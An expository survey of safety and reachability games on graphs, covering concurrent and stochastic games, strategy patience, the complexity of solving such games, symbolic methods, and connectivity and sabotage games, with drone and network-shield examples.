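The value of a game for a player is the highest probability of winning that the player can guarantee, or come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing. In the 2008 paper, Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger use an older theorem to give the general form of the complement rule, with probabilities in place of yes and no. The agent's value for staying in *F* and the environment's value for reaching *V* ∖ *F* add up to 1. For example, if the agent can keep the play safe with probability 0.7 at best, the environment can force it out with probability 0.3.

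The strategies behind these values are less symmetric. De Alfaro and his co-authors distinguish three degrees of certainty for a player who wants to reach a target:

- **Sure:** one strategy reaches it in every possible play.
- **Almost sure:** one strategy reaches it with probability 1.
- **Limit sure:** for every ε > 0, some strategy reaches it with probability at least 1 − ε, but the strategy may depend on ε.

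Sure, almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide in turn-based games without chance. In concurrent games they differ for reachability but still coincide for safety. Suppose the agent cannot be sure of staying safe. Then its state lies in one of a series of layers around the unsafe states, as in the attractor. In each layer, the environment has a response to every agent action that leads closer to the unsafe states. The environment does not know the agent's action, but if it has at most *m* actions and picks one uniformly at random, it finds a suitable response with probability at least 1/*m*. From layer *k*, it therefore causes a violation within *k* rounds with probability at least 1/*m*^*k*, whatever the agent does. With ten actions and three layers, this is at least one in a thousand. The agent's value is then below 1, so it cannot come arbitrarily close to certain safety.

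A state allows safety with probability 1 only if it allows absolute safety, and then the agent has an action that is safe whatever the environment does at the same moment. The turn-based drone game, in which the wind's move can depend on the drone's current heading, therefore has the same safe cells as a game in which the drone and the wind move simultaneously, and a list of forbidden actions is still enough for a shield.

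Such a list is not enough for reaching a target. Anand and colleagues describe two robots on a grid of four cells, each of which can move clockwise or anticlockwise. One robot has to enter a green cell alone. If it picks its direction by a fixed rule, the other robot can always pick a direction that stops it. If the first robot gives both directions a positive probability, it succeeds with probability 1.

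### The snowball game

A player may have no best strategy even when allowed to randomise. In the standard example, known as the snowball game or Hide-or-Run, a runner hiding behind a small hill wants to get home dry, and a thrower has a single snowball.

| | Thrower waits | Thrower throws |
|---|---|---|
| **Runner hides** | they play another round | the snowball misses and the runner gets home |
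| **Runner runs** | the runner gets home | the snowball hits the runner |

An agent that has to reach a goal acts as the reachability player, while one that has to keep something from happening acts as the safety player.

Suppose the runner runs with probability 0.01 in each round and otherwise hides. The thrower has only one snowball, which can hit only if the runner runs in the round it is thrown, so it hits with probability at most 0.01. If the thrower never throws, the runner eventually runs and gets home. Either way, the runner wins with probability at least 0.99.

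Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games*, derive this from an equation. Let the runner run with probability ε and the thrower throw with probability *x* in each round, and let *p* be the runner's probability of getting home. Then

*p* = ε(1 − *x*) + (1 − ε)*x* + (1 − ε)(1 − *x*)*p*.

The first two terms are the ways to get home in the current round, and the last is the case in which both players do nothing and the game starts again. Solving for *p* gives

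*p* = 1 − *x*ε / (ε + *x*(1 − ε)).

With ε = 0.01, the runner wins with probability 0.995 if *x* is also 0.01, and with probability 0.99 if the thrower throws in the first round. Since the runner's strategy is the same in every round, the thrower cannot gain by varying *x* from round to round, so 0.99 is the worst case.

By choosing a small enough ε, the runner can win with probability as close to 1 as it likes, so the value of the game for the runner is 1. But no strategy attains this value. If the runner never runs (ε = 0), the thrower can wait forever and the runner never gets home, so the runner's guarantee drops to 0. If the runner runs with positive probability in some round, the thrower can wait until the first such round to throw, and hits with positive probability.

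Getting closer to 1 also takes longer. Against a thrower who never throws, the runner needs 100 rounds on average with ε = 0.01 and a million with ε = 0.000001.

### Why staying has a best strategy

In a finite concurrent game, a player who has to stay in a set always has an optimal positional strategy, though the player may have to randomise. A player who has to reach a set may have no optimal strategy, but for every ε > 0 has a positional strategy that is within ε of optimal.

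Kiefer and colleagues give a short proof for safety. The value of a state is the best probability of staying safe from there. In each state, the agent chooses action probabilities that maximise the expected value of the next state against the worst response. With finitely many actions, such a choice exists. If the agent always plays this way, the expected value never falls from one step to the next. An unsafe state has value 0 and no state has a value above 1, so if the starting state has value 0.7, the play stays safe with probability at least 0.7. Otherwise, the expected value would eventually drop below 0.7.

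The same recipe fails for the runner. The hiding place has value 1, and hiding preserves this value whether the thrower waits or throws, while running risks a drop to 0. A runner who follows the recipe therefore hides in every round and never gets home, even though the value stays at 1. Preserving the value is enough for a player who has to stay in a set, because that player can win by doing nothing forever. A player who has to reach a set must also make progress, which always carries some risk in this game.

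If an optimal strategy for reaching a target exists, then there is also an optimal positional strategy, which needs no memory. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021) proved this in *Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games*, and Kiefer and colleagues give a simpler proof.

The safety result holds only if the agent has finitely many actions. Kiefer and colleagues describe a single state with infinitely many actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂, ..., where *a*_*i* causes a crash with probability 1/2^(*i*+1). An agent that starts with *a*₁₀ and takes the next action each round crashes with probability at most 1/2¹⁰ over the infinite play. An agent that looks only at the current state must choose actions with the same probabilities in every round, so its risk per round never shrinks and it crashes with probability 1. Safety in such a game therefore requires memory, so a table of states is not enough.

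### Optimal strategies are not dual either

In the snowball game, the thrower's value is 0, so every strategy of the thrower is optimal, but some are still better than others. *Beyond Optimality* (Asadi, Brice and Henzinger, 2026) describes a strategy in which the thrower throws with probability 1/4 in the first round, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on. If the runner never runs, then with probability about 0.578 the thrower never throws and the runner stays behind the hill forever. If the runner runs with positive probability in some round, the snowball hits with positive probability. The thrower therefore wins with positive probability against every strategy of the runner, although the runner can make that probability as small as it likes.

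The paper calls such a strategy hyperoptimal because it always yields strictly more than the value. In this game, it needs unlimited memory, since the thrower has to know which round it is. Equivalently, the thrower secretly tosses a coin before the game and, depending on the result, either never throws or throws with probability 1/2 in each round.

Asadi and colleagues disprove another natural duality, that one player has a hyperoptimal strategy exactly when the other has no optimal one. They change one outcome of the snowball game: the thrower loses one point if the runner gets home dry, but only half a point for throwing while the runner hides. All other outcomes score zero. The value for the thrower is now −0.5, and throwing at once guarantees it.

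The runner still has no optimal strategy, for the same reason as before, but the thrower has no hyperoptimal one. If the thrower throws with probability above 1/2 in every round, the runner can hide until the throw comes, and the thrower loses exactly half a point. If the thrower throws with probability 1/2 or less in some round, the runner can hide until that round and then run, and the thrower loses at least half a point on average. So exchanging the players' roles turns a statement about values into its exact opposite, but may not do the same to a statement about which strategies exist.

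### How small the probabilities must get

In the snowball game, winning with probability 0.99 requires running with probability at most 0.01. In larger games, the required probabilities can be far smaller. *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience*, by Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen, defines the patience of a positional strategy as 1 divided by the smallest positive probability it uses. The paper links several snowball games into one called Purgatory.

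Dante starts on the first of seven terraces. Each day Lucifer hides a penny and Dante guesses whether it shows heads or tails. A correct guess takes him up one terrace, or into Paradise if he is on the seventh. If he wrongly guesses heads, he goes back to the first terrace, but if he wrongly guesses tails, he loses forever. Guessing tails corresponds to running in the snowball game.

Dante's value is 1, but he has to guess tails extremely rarely. Suppose Lucifer shows heads up to some terrace and tails on all the later ones. Dante loses if he guesses tails on that terrace. If he survives, he has to guess tails on every later terrace in a row to reach Paradise, and otherwise he starts again from the bottom. So his probability of guessing tails on that terrace must be small even compared with the product of his probabilities of guessing tails on all the later ones. If a total risk of ε is acceptable,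 he can guess tails with probability about ε on the last terrace, but only about ε² on the one before, then ε⁴, then ε⁸, with the exponent doubling at each earlier terrace.

For *n* terraces and a winning probability of 1 − ε, with ε below 1/2, Hansen and colleagues prove that the patience must be at least ((1 − ε)/ε²)^(2^(*n*−2)). With seven terraces and a winning probability of 3/4, this is 12³², so Dante must use a probability of at most about 3 × 10⁻³⁵. (The paper prints 3.4 × 10⁻³⁴, an arithmetic slip.) Any strategy with this guarantee lets Lucifer keep Dante in Purgatory for roughly 10²⁵ years, and adapting to Lucifer's past moves does not help much. If Dante tosses a fair coin each day, he gets out within a week with probability 1/128.

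Hansen and colleagues also show that in every game where the total number of actions, *m*, is at least 61, each player has a near-optimal strategy that uses no positive probability smaller than ε^(2^(42*m*)). This bound and the previous one are both doubly exponential, but their actual values are very far apart.

Any strategy is optimal for Lucifer in this game, because his value is 0. *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen, 2015) shows that staying in a set is not always this easy. In its Purgatory Duel, a coin toss before each climb decides which player has to climb, and the player with the safety objective wins if play never ends. Both players then need to use doubly exponentially small probabilities.

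However, the safety player needs such tiny probabilities only in games with many different values. If every state has value 0 or 1, the safety player never has to randomise, while the reachability player may need doubly exponential patience. If the number of different values is fixed, exponential patience is enough for the safety player. A shield with an absolute guarantee operates only in states of value 1, so these tiny probabilities matter only to a designer who accepts some risk.

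Such a designer also has to be careful when computing the values. The usual method, value iteration, calculates the value for one round, then for two, and so on. For the runner in the snowball game, this gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, or *t*/(*t* + 1) after *t* rounds, which approaches the true value of 1 from below. For the thrower, it gives 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which approaches the true value of 0 from above. If the program stops after 99 rounds, it underestimates the runner's chances by 0.01 and overestimates the thrower's by the same amount. Stopping early is therefore harmless for an agent that has to reach a goal, but it makes an agent that has to stay safe look safer than it is.

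Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger (2012), in *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games*, give an algorithm that approaches the safety value from below, replacing an earlier version whose convergence proof contained an error. The new algorithm produces a sequence of positional strategies, each at least as safe as the one before. Running it alongside value iteration gives lower and upper bounds on the value, so the designer can stop once the two are close enough.

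## How much computation does each game need?

If an engineer lists every state and move, a computer can solve a safety game or a reachability game in time proportional to the number of moves. But engineers usually describe a system by its variables, and a short description can define a graph too large for any computer. Some requirements, such as visiting several targets, can take a lot of computation even on a small graph.

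### Games on a listed graph

*Generalised Reachability Games* (Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2026) describes reachability games as complete for P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. This means that the games are in P and a very simple program can translate any other problem in P into one.

Evaluating a circuit of AND and OR gates with fixed inputs can be reduced to solving a reachability game. Each gate and each input becomes a state. The agent chooses the move at OR gates and the environment chooses at AND gates, and each move goes from a gate to one of the gates or inputs that feed it. The agent can force the play from the output gate to an input with value 1 exactly when the circuit outputs 1. Every play ends at some input and stays there, so reaching a 1 is the same as avoiding every 0. Reachability games and safety games are therefore both complete for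 P.

Solving either game is P-complete, which probably limits how much parallel hardware can speed it up. A problem parallelises well if a polynomial number of processors can solve it in time that grows no faster than a power of log *n*. If either game had such an algorithm, every problem in P would have one, which most researchers doubt.

Ordinary path search has a shortcut. A program finds all pairs of states one move apart, joins these pairs into paths of up to two moves, then four, and so on, so 20 doublings cover a graph with a million states. This shortcut fails in a game because a strategy leads to a set of possible halfway states, from which the environment picks one, rather than to a single state, and *n* states have 2^*n* subsets.

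More processors can still help in practice. They can check all the states in one round of the attractor construction at once, but the rounds must run one after another. If the wind can force a collision only from within a few cells of a building, there are few rounds and the work parallelises well. The chain of 1,000 agent states from the earlier section needs 1,000 rounds on any number of processors.

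### Each variable doubles the graph

A system with *n* yes/no variables has 2^*n* states, one for each combination of values. This growth is known as the state explosion.

| Variables | States | Memory at one bit per state | Time at ten million states per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 131 kilobytes | 0.1 seconds |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 141 terabytes | 3.6 years |

Fifty variables is a small number. In Hsain and Almuhammadi's network game, each computer is in one of five conditions, so ten computers have almost ten million combinations and twenty have about 10¹⁴. A program with a single 64-bit counter has more states than either network.

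Deciding who wins a game described by variables or by a program with finitely many states is EXPTIME-complete. The obvious algorithm writes out the graph and computes the attractor, which takes exponential time. No algorithm can solve all these games in polynomial time, because every problem solvable in exponential time translates into such a game, and some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

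This lower bound does not depend on any unproved assumption. Many others depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to find a satisfying assignment for a logical formula. Those bounds lost their justification in October 2026, when OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the hypothesis is false. If a description allows infinitely many states, there may be no algorithm for solving the game, as with some games on growing networks.

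### Solving a game without listing its states

A bound that holds for all games doesn't rule out methods that work well on many of them. Symbolic algorithms store a set of states as a formula or a diagram and operate on the whole set at once. Svozil describes this as giving up some access to the graph in exchange for an efficient representation.

*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a controller runs a pump in a mine. The environment sets two variables, "high water" and "methane", and the controller sets "pump". If the water is high, the pump must be on at the next step. If there is methane, the pump must be off at the next step, because running it could cause an explosion.

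The controller has to break one of the rules in any state with both high water and methane. The formula "high water and methane" describes the two lost states out of eight. If the mine had 47 more variables for lamps and lifts, the same short formula would describe 2⁴⁸ states.

The next round finds the states from which the environment can force the play into this set. The environment moves first, so these are the states where some choice of water and methane leads into the set for every choice of the pump. If the environment can set both variables freely, every state qualifies, and the controller has lost after one round. Georgescu and colleagues assume that high water and high methane never occur together. Under this assumption, the round adds no states, and the winning region consists of all states where water and methane are not both high.

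Programs often store such formulas as binary decision diagrams, which test the variables in a fixed order, branch on each value, and merge branches that continue in the same way. Programs can compute union, intersection and the one-step forcing operator directly on the diagrams.

The size of a binary decision diagram can depend heavily on the order of its variables. Suppose there are 25 pairs of variables, and the condition is that both variables are true in at least one pair. A diagram that tests the two members of each pair together needs 50 decision nodes. One that tests all the first members before any of the second needs about 67 million, because it has to distinguish every combination of values of the first members.

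Alternatively, the engineer can use a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The engineer proposes a set of states, and the solver searches it for a state from which the environment can force the play out of the set. If there is one, the program removes it, along with other states that fail for the same reason, and searches again. If there is none, the set is enforceable.

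The number of variables doesn't reliably predict whether these methods will succeed. In 1990, Burch, Clarke and colleagues reported using decision diagrams to check circuits with more than 10²⁰ states, which takes at least 67 yes/no variables, although those circuits had no opponent. But the round-by-round method can fail on a game in which a 50-bit counter runs down to a crash. Each set "the counter is at most *k*" has a tiny diagram, but each round adds only one state, so the method needs about 10¹⁵ rounds.

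### Many invariants cost no more than one

Suppose the drone must avoid buildings, stay out of a no-fly zone and keep its battery above 10%. A play satisfies all three invariants exactly when it stays in the intersection of the three safe sets. The engineer can therefore solve one safety game on the same graph, with this intersection as the safe set, and could do the same for a hundred invariants.

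The engineer must intersect the rules' safe sets before solving the game. A drone that can only go north into a building or south into a no-fly zone can obey either rule but not both, so its state is in the winning region of each separate game but not of the combined game.

Safety rules that depend on the past take more computation to combine, because each has its own automaton. The drone's 30-minute rule needed 32 automaton states. Ten orders that arrive at different times, each with its own 30-minute limit, can need up to 32¹⁰ = 2⁵⁰ combinations of states.

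### Reaching several targets

A drone that has to deliver several packages in any order plays a generalised reachability game, in which the agent must visit at least one state from each of *k* target sets. In *The surprising complexity of generalized reachability games*, Fijalkow and Horn (2010) proved that deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete, even on an explicitly listed graph. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

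This is because the agent may have to remember which targets it has visited. In a game with two moves, for example, the environment chooses between states *a* and *b*, and then the agent chooses between *c* and *d*. The targets are {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *d*}. If the environment chose *a*, the agent needs *d*, and if it chose *b*, the agent needs *c*. The agent chooses from the same state in both cases, so no positional strategy wins, but a strategy with memory does.

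Such games can encode logical formulas. Each choice sets a variable to true or false, and each target is a condition that requires at least one of several listed choices. The agent sets the variables marked "there exists", and the environment sets those marked "for all". The agent has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true, and deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The encoding needs only three states per target.

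Polynomial memory is enough because an agent that can win can do so within *n* · *k* moves, at most *n* for each target, and a program can explore all plays of that length one at a time. A polynomial-time algorithm for these games would prove that P equals NP. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

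The direct solution adds the set of visited targets to the state. The result is an ordinary reachability game, but it takes 2^*k* times as long to solve because there are 2^*k* such sets. The drone's grid of 100 cells has 1,200 moves without the deadline. With ten packages, each of which may go to any of three lockers, the game has about 1.2 million moves and is easy to solve, but with thirty packages it has more than a trillion moves.

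Fijalkow and Horn also show that the agent can need 2^*k* − 1 memory states. In their example, put in terms of the drone, the environment repeatedly names one of *k* customers. The drone can visit that customer and return, or visit all the others and end the flight. It should return the first time a customer comes up and end the flight when one comes up again. So it has to remember exactly who has had a visit, which takes 1,023 memory states for ten customers. (It needs no memory state for "everyone", because it has then won.)

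The environment needs less memory than the agent. If it can still win after the agent has visited a certain set of targets, the same strategy wins when the agent has visited only some of them. The environment therefore only has to distinguish the largest such sets, meaning those not contained in another, and with ten targets there are at most 252.

#### When several targets are easy

If every package has a single address, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Bose and colleagues compute the agent's attractor to each target separately. If, in every pair of attractors, one contains the other, the agent can win from every state that lies in all of them. Otherwise it cannot win from any state.

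The seven-state graph shows why. The agent can force a visit to state 3 from {1, 2, 3, 7} and to state 4 from {1, 2, 4, 7}, and neither set contains the other. From state 1 the agent can reach either target. But the environment moves to 6 after a visit to 3, and to 5, which leads only to 6, after a visit to 4, so the agent can never be sure of visiting both. With targets 7 and 3, the attractors are {1, 2, 7} and {1, 2, 3, 7}. The first lies inside the second, so the agent visits 7 first and then 3. This order works whatever the environment does, and the agent only has to remember which target comes next.

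Targets with several states are also easy to handle if the designer fixes the order of the targets in advance. The program computes the attractor to the last target, then the attractor to those states of the previous target that lie in the attractor just computed, and so on back to the first target. This takes *k* attractor computations for *k* targets.

Bose and colleagues merge Fijalkow and Horn's work with results from 2025 and refine the bound. If *p* targets are single states and *k* targets are larger, the running time is proportional to *m* · *p* · 2^*k*, where *m* is the number of moves. Only the larger targets cause exponential growth, so a drone with a hundred fixed addresses and five packages for lockers has an easy problem. The cost also depends on who makes the choices:

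| Who chooses | One state per target | At most two states | Three or more states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players | polynomial | left open in July 2026 | PSPACE-complete |
| Only the agent | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Only the environment | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |

If the agent cannot visit every target, it might try to visit as many as possible. Bose and colleagues prove that maximising this number is coNP-hard when each target is a single state, although deciding whether the agent can visit all of them takes only polynomial time. Maximisation also becomes polynomial if the agent must name its targets before the game and only those count, but the answer can change. In one of their examples, the agent can choose a branch where it is sure to visit two targets, but the environment decides which two. If it has to name its targets in advance, it can guarantee only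 one, on the other branch.

### Requirements in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express all the requirements so far and many more. Its formulas combine statements about the current state with operators such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually". One of the mine's rules reads "always, if the water is high, then next the pump is on".

To find a strategy that satisfies a formula, a program first translates the formula into an automaton that reads the play. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) explains that the product of this automaton with the game graph is a parity game. In a parity game, every state has a number, and the agent wins if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even.

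Most of the computation comes from the automaton, which can have doubly exponentially many states in the length of the formula. For scale, 2^(2^*n*) is 65,536 for *n* = 4, about four billion for *n* = 5, and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for *n* = 6. Computing strategies for full LTL takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, so a faster algorithm for parity games would not remove the problem.

Designers therefore often restrict themselves to a fragment called GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1. A GR(1) specification has the form "if the environment keeps its assumptions, then the agent keeps its guarantees". Each side can contain three kinds of condition:

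- a condition on the initial state;
- rules that every single move must obey;
- conditions that must become true again and again, forever.

For example, a drone might have to visit its depot and its charging station again and again, provided that the wind keeps dying down.

Solving a GR(1) game takes time polynomial in the number of states, which is fast enough for Georgescu and colleagues to recompute a shield while the system is running. GR(1) avoids the exponential growth in computation that a large formula can cause. But each state is a combination of variable values, so the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and 50 Boolean variables give 2⁵⁰ states.

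Visiting several targets again and again is easier than visiting each of them once. An agent with ten recurring goals can pursue them in a fixed rotation, so it needs only ten memory states to remember which goal is next. The rotation works because a winning agent must always be able to return to every goal, whatever it has visited before.

### Adding chance moves

A turn-based stochastic game can model the drone when it faces both random gusts and another aircraft that may behave in any way. Some states belong to the agent, some to the environment, and some to chance. In a chance state, the next state is random with known probabilities.

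If the agent must stay safe with probability 1, random moves don't make the game harder to solve. Any crash happens after finitely many moves, so a crash that random moves can cause has positive probability. The designer can therefore treat the chance states as environment states and solve an ordinary safety game in linear time.

It is harder to decide whether the agent can reach a target, or stay safe, with at least a given probability, such as 1/2. This problem is in both NP and coNP, so every "yes" or "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The proof is a positional strategy for the player who can enforce the answer. Once that strategy is fixed, only the opponent and chance remain, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the opponent's best reply in polynomial time. The hard part is finding the right strategy among exponentially many.

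Researchers spent decades looking for a polynomial-time algorithm. *Faster Algorithm for Turn-based Stochastic Games with Bounded Treewidth*, by Chatterjee, Meggendorfer and colleagues, called its existence a major open question and reported that all deterministic algorithms known at the time took exponential time in the worst case. In July 2026, Zwick's *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm* tightened the analysis of an algorithm that is faster than exponential but still far from polynomial.

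In October, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of proofs by an OpenAI model, listed quasipolynomial algorithms for stochastic games and for mean-payoff games, in which the agent tries to keep its long-run average reward above a threshold. A quasipolynomial algorithm's running time has a bound such as *n*^(log *n*), where *n* is the number of states. For a million states, this bound has 120 digits, while 2^*n* has about 301,000.

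*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) instead approximates the value of each state, which depends on the maximum, minimum or average of its successors' values. If later results count slightly less than earlier ones, applying these rules to any two guesses brings the guesses closer together. The true values are the only guess that the rules leave unchanged, and a sufficiently accurate approximation of them yields the exact solution.

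Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (November 2026) lists a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the optimal strategy in a zero-sum stochastic game with perfect information, and states no limit on the number of chance states. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games with a Fixed Number of Random Positions* (2026) covers average rewards when that number is fixed. Reachability games with a fixed number of chance states were long known to be solvable in polynomial time. Parity games and mean-payoff games translate into stochastic games in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for all stochastic games would also solve both in polynomial time.

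To build a shield, a designer needs to know which moves are safe, as well as who wins. Solving a safety game gives both, because every move that stays in the winning region is safe. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them from scratch* (2026) shows that in games with average rewards, by contrast, a designer who already knows the value of every state may have as much work left to find a strategy as one who starts with nothing.

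## What if the environment can only destroy and the agent can only repair?

In the games so far, the graph stays the same for the whole play. Some environments do lasting damage to it: an intruder can take a server offline, and a storm can wreck a charging station that a drone depends on. The agent may be able to repair such damage, in which case the environment can only destroy and the agent can only repair or build. In the connectivity games of Grüner and colleagues, for example, the environment ("Destructor") deletes nodes of a communication network, and the agent ("Constructor") has to keep the network connected or connect a disconnected one.

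### One spare relay

Suppose a network has two servers that never fail but have no direct link. They communicate only through relays, each linked to both servers. In each round, the environment deletes one relay or passes, and then the agent creates one or passes. The network is connected as long as it has at least one relay.

If there are no relays at the start, the agent can connect the network on its first turn but can't keep it connected, because the environment deletes the new relay every round. If there are two relays at the start, the agent can keep the network connected forever, because one relay remains after each deletion and the agent replaces the other.

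| Relays when the environment moves | Can the agent get the network connected? | Can it keep the network connected? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | no |
| 1 | yes, it already is | no |
| 2 or more | yes, it already is | yes |

This game is still determined, meaning that one of the two players has a winning strategy from any starting position. But because the players have different moves, exchanging their roles can produce a game that the original program cannot handle. For example, a program written for agents that build relays to connect a network cannot handle the exchanged game, in which the agent deletes relays to disconnect it.

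A more general program that accepts builders and deleters in either role cannot exist for the full set of rules, because the builder's reachability problem alone is undecidable.

### The rules of the full game

In the full game, each node is strong, weak or deleted, and carries a label from a finite list. The environment moves first. On each turn it deletes one weak node or passes. It can't delete strong nodes, which represent the places where the network's operator has maintenance resources. The agent passes or applies one rule from a list that the designer fixes in advance. There are three types of rule:

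- **Relabelling** changes the labels of two neighbouring nodes, neither of them deleted. This models data that passes from one node to the other.
- **Movement** shifts the strength of a strong node to a neighbour and leaves the old node weak. If the neighbour was deleted, the move restores it.
- **Creation** adds a new node, either strong or weak, with links to a chosen set of strong nodes.

Each rule applies only to nodes with certain labels. The servers in the relay example are strong nodes, and the agent's only rule creates a weak node with links to both servers. The model has no rule for cutting a link, but a designer can represent each link as a node.

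Grüner and colleagues give the example of a network of unreliable nodes with two fixed clients and two mobile maintenance units. The environment can cut the clients off from each other if the units can only move, but if the units can also create a node between them, the agent can keep the network connected forever by replacing that node whenever the environment deletes it.

### What a program can decide

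Given a network and a list of rules, a program should decide whether the agent wins. The answer depends on which types of rule the list may contain:

| What the agent can do | Deciding whether it can connect the network | Deciding whether it can keep the network connected |
|---|---|---|
| create, move and relabel | undecidable | undecidable |
| create and relabel, but not move | undecidable | solvable in exponential time |
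| create strong nodes only, move and relabel | undecidable | PSPACE-complete |
| create weak nodes and move, but not relabel | undecidable | left open |
| move and relabel, but not create | PSPACE-hard, solvable in exponential time | PSPACE-complete |
| only move, with the same label on every node | NP-hard, solvable in polynomial memory | PSPACE-complete |

The duality fails in the third row. If the agent can't create weak nodes, a program can decide every safety game, but no program can decide every reachability game. So no program can translate these reachability games into safety games with the same restriction.

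From any given network, each player has only finitely many moves that lead to different results, so if the environment can force a disconnection in the safety game, it can do so within some fixed number of moves. A program that checks all plays of one move, then all plays of two moves, and so on will eventually discover this. But if the agent can keep the network connected forever, the search never ends. In the reachability game, the search ends if the agent can connect the network, but may run forever if it can't. "Undecidable" means that no method, however clever, can determine the winner of every game.

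### Building a computer out of nodes

The undecidability proofs use Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite table of instructions. No program can decide for every such machine whether it will ever stop.

For reachability, the agent can simulate the machine by itself. A row of labelled nodes serves as the tape, with the labels as symbols. The agent carries out each instruction by changing labels, and creates another node when it needs more tape. The designer chooses the rules so that the agent can join the separate parts of the network if and only if the machine stops. This works even if the environment passes on every turn, so the difficulty doesn't come from the opponent. Grüner and colleagues show that either strong creation with relabelling or weak creation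 with movement is enough for this proof.

In the safety game, the agent begins with a connected network and can simply do nothing unless the environment threatens that connection, so the proof needs an environment that forces it to simulate the machine. The construction extends the relay example. Two strong nodes depend on weak relays for their connection, and the environment can delete one relay per turn, but now the agent can create a relay only as part of simulating the machine. While the machine runs, each instruction provides a new relay. Once it stops, the agent can create no more, and the environment deletes the remaining relays one by one. The agent can therefore keep the network connected exactly when the machine runs forever.

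The tape in this proof consists mostly of deleted nodes. A deleted node keeps its label, so it still stores a symbol. Only two neighbouring cells, at the position of the head, are strong at any time. To follow the head, the agent moves the strength of these cells along the row, which restores deleted cells in front and leaves a weak cell behind. The environment has to delete this weak cell immediately, because if three cells in a row were ever active, a relabelling rule would give the agent a special label that let it create relays forever without running the machine. The environment would otherwise have used that turn to delete a relay, so the agent can safely use a turn to move. Extra marks in the labels stop the agent from moving back and forth forever instead of carrying out instructions.

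### Why some safety games stay manageable

The safety game becomes decidable if we remove either movement or weak creation. Both results start from the fact that the environment gains nothing by passing, because the agent can then pass too and leave the network unchanged and connected. We can therefore assume that the environment deletes a weak node on every turn as long as one exists.

If the agent can't move strong nodes, it can't restore a deleted node, so a program can ignore deleted nodes. The environment deletes one node per round and the agent adds at most one, so the network never has more active nodes than it had at the start. There are finitely many networks of this size, though their number can be exponential. The program can therefore list them all and solve an ordinary safety game in exponential time. This argument fails if the agent can both move strong nodes and create weak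 ones, because deleted nodes can then accumulate without limit and the agent can still restore them.

If the agent can move strong nodes but can't create weak ones, the number of weak nodes before each environment move never rises. The environment deletes one weak node per round, and the agent can offset this only by moving a strong node onto a deleted one, which restores that node and leaves a weak one behind. After any other move by the agent, the count is one lower than in the round before. Once it reaches zero, every remaining node is strong and the agent has won.

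This leaves long stretches in which the count stays the same, and a loop argument limits their length. Suppose the agent moves a strong node around a loop and restores nodes that the environment deleted earlier in the same stretch. By the end of the loop, those deletions have achieved nothing. If the environment needed all of them, the agent could repeat the loop forever and win. So if the environment has a winning strategy, at least one of the deletions was unnecessary, and the environment can skip it and move on to the next useful one.

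Grüner and colleagues conclude that if the environment can win on a network that starts with *n* active nodes, *s* of them strong, it needs at most *s*(2*n* − *s*)³ deletions. With ten nodes, two of them strong, the bound is 11,664 deletions. The formula treats *s* as fixed. If the agent creates strong nodes, *s* can grow, but not beyond *n* while the outcome is still open, so the bound stays polynomial. A program can therefore explore all the plays in polynomial memory, as in the games with several targets.

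A similar argument covers reachability if the agent can only move strong nodes and all labels are the same. A loop helps the agent only if it restores a node the agent needs or makes the environment delete one, and each can be useful only a limited number of times. If the agent can connect a network of *n* nodes, including deleted ones, with *s* strong nodes, it needs at most 2*sn*² − 1 moves, or 399 for ten nodes with two strong ones. The problem is still NP-hard, because placing the strong nodes well can be as hard as vertex cover, the problem of choosing a given number of nodes in a graph so that every edge has at least one of them at an end.

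### What remained open

Grüner and colleagues could not determine whether safety is decidable if the agent can create and move nodes but not relabel them. They also left open whether reachability is decidable if the agent has only creation rules. For networks without creation, their lower and upper bounds for reachability don't match. If the agent may make several moves and label changes per turn, these games become EXPTIME-complete.

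Grüner and colleagues published a journal version in *Theoretical Computer Science* in 2013. Radmacher's 2012 doctoral thesis, listed in RWTH Aachen's *Publikationen von Frank Radmacher*, is on routing and connectivity in dynamic networks. More recent papers on damaged graphs have mostly studied sabotage games, a different family, and the ones discussed below do not settle the open cases.

### Sabotage games

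In a sabotage game, the agent is a runner that moves along the edges of a graph, and the environment is a saboteur that deletes one edge after each of the runner's moves. Johan van Benthem introduced these games with the example of a traveller on a railway network where a demon keeps cancelling connections. The runner usually has to reach a target, and deciding whether it can is PSPACE-complete. *Quantitative Games under Failures* (Brihaye, Geeraerts and colleagues, 2015) reports that the problem is also PSPACE-complete when the runner has a safety objective.

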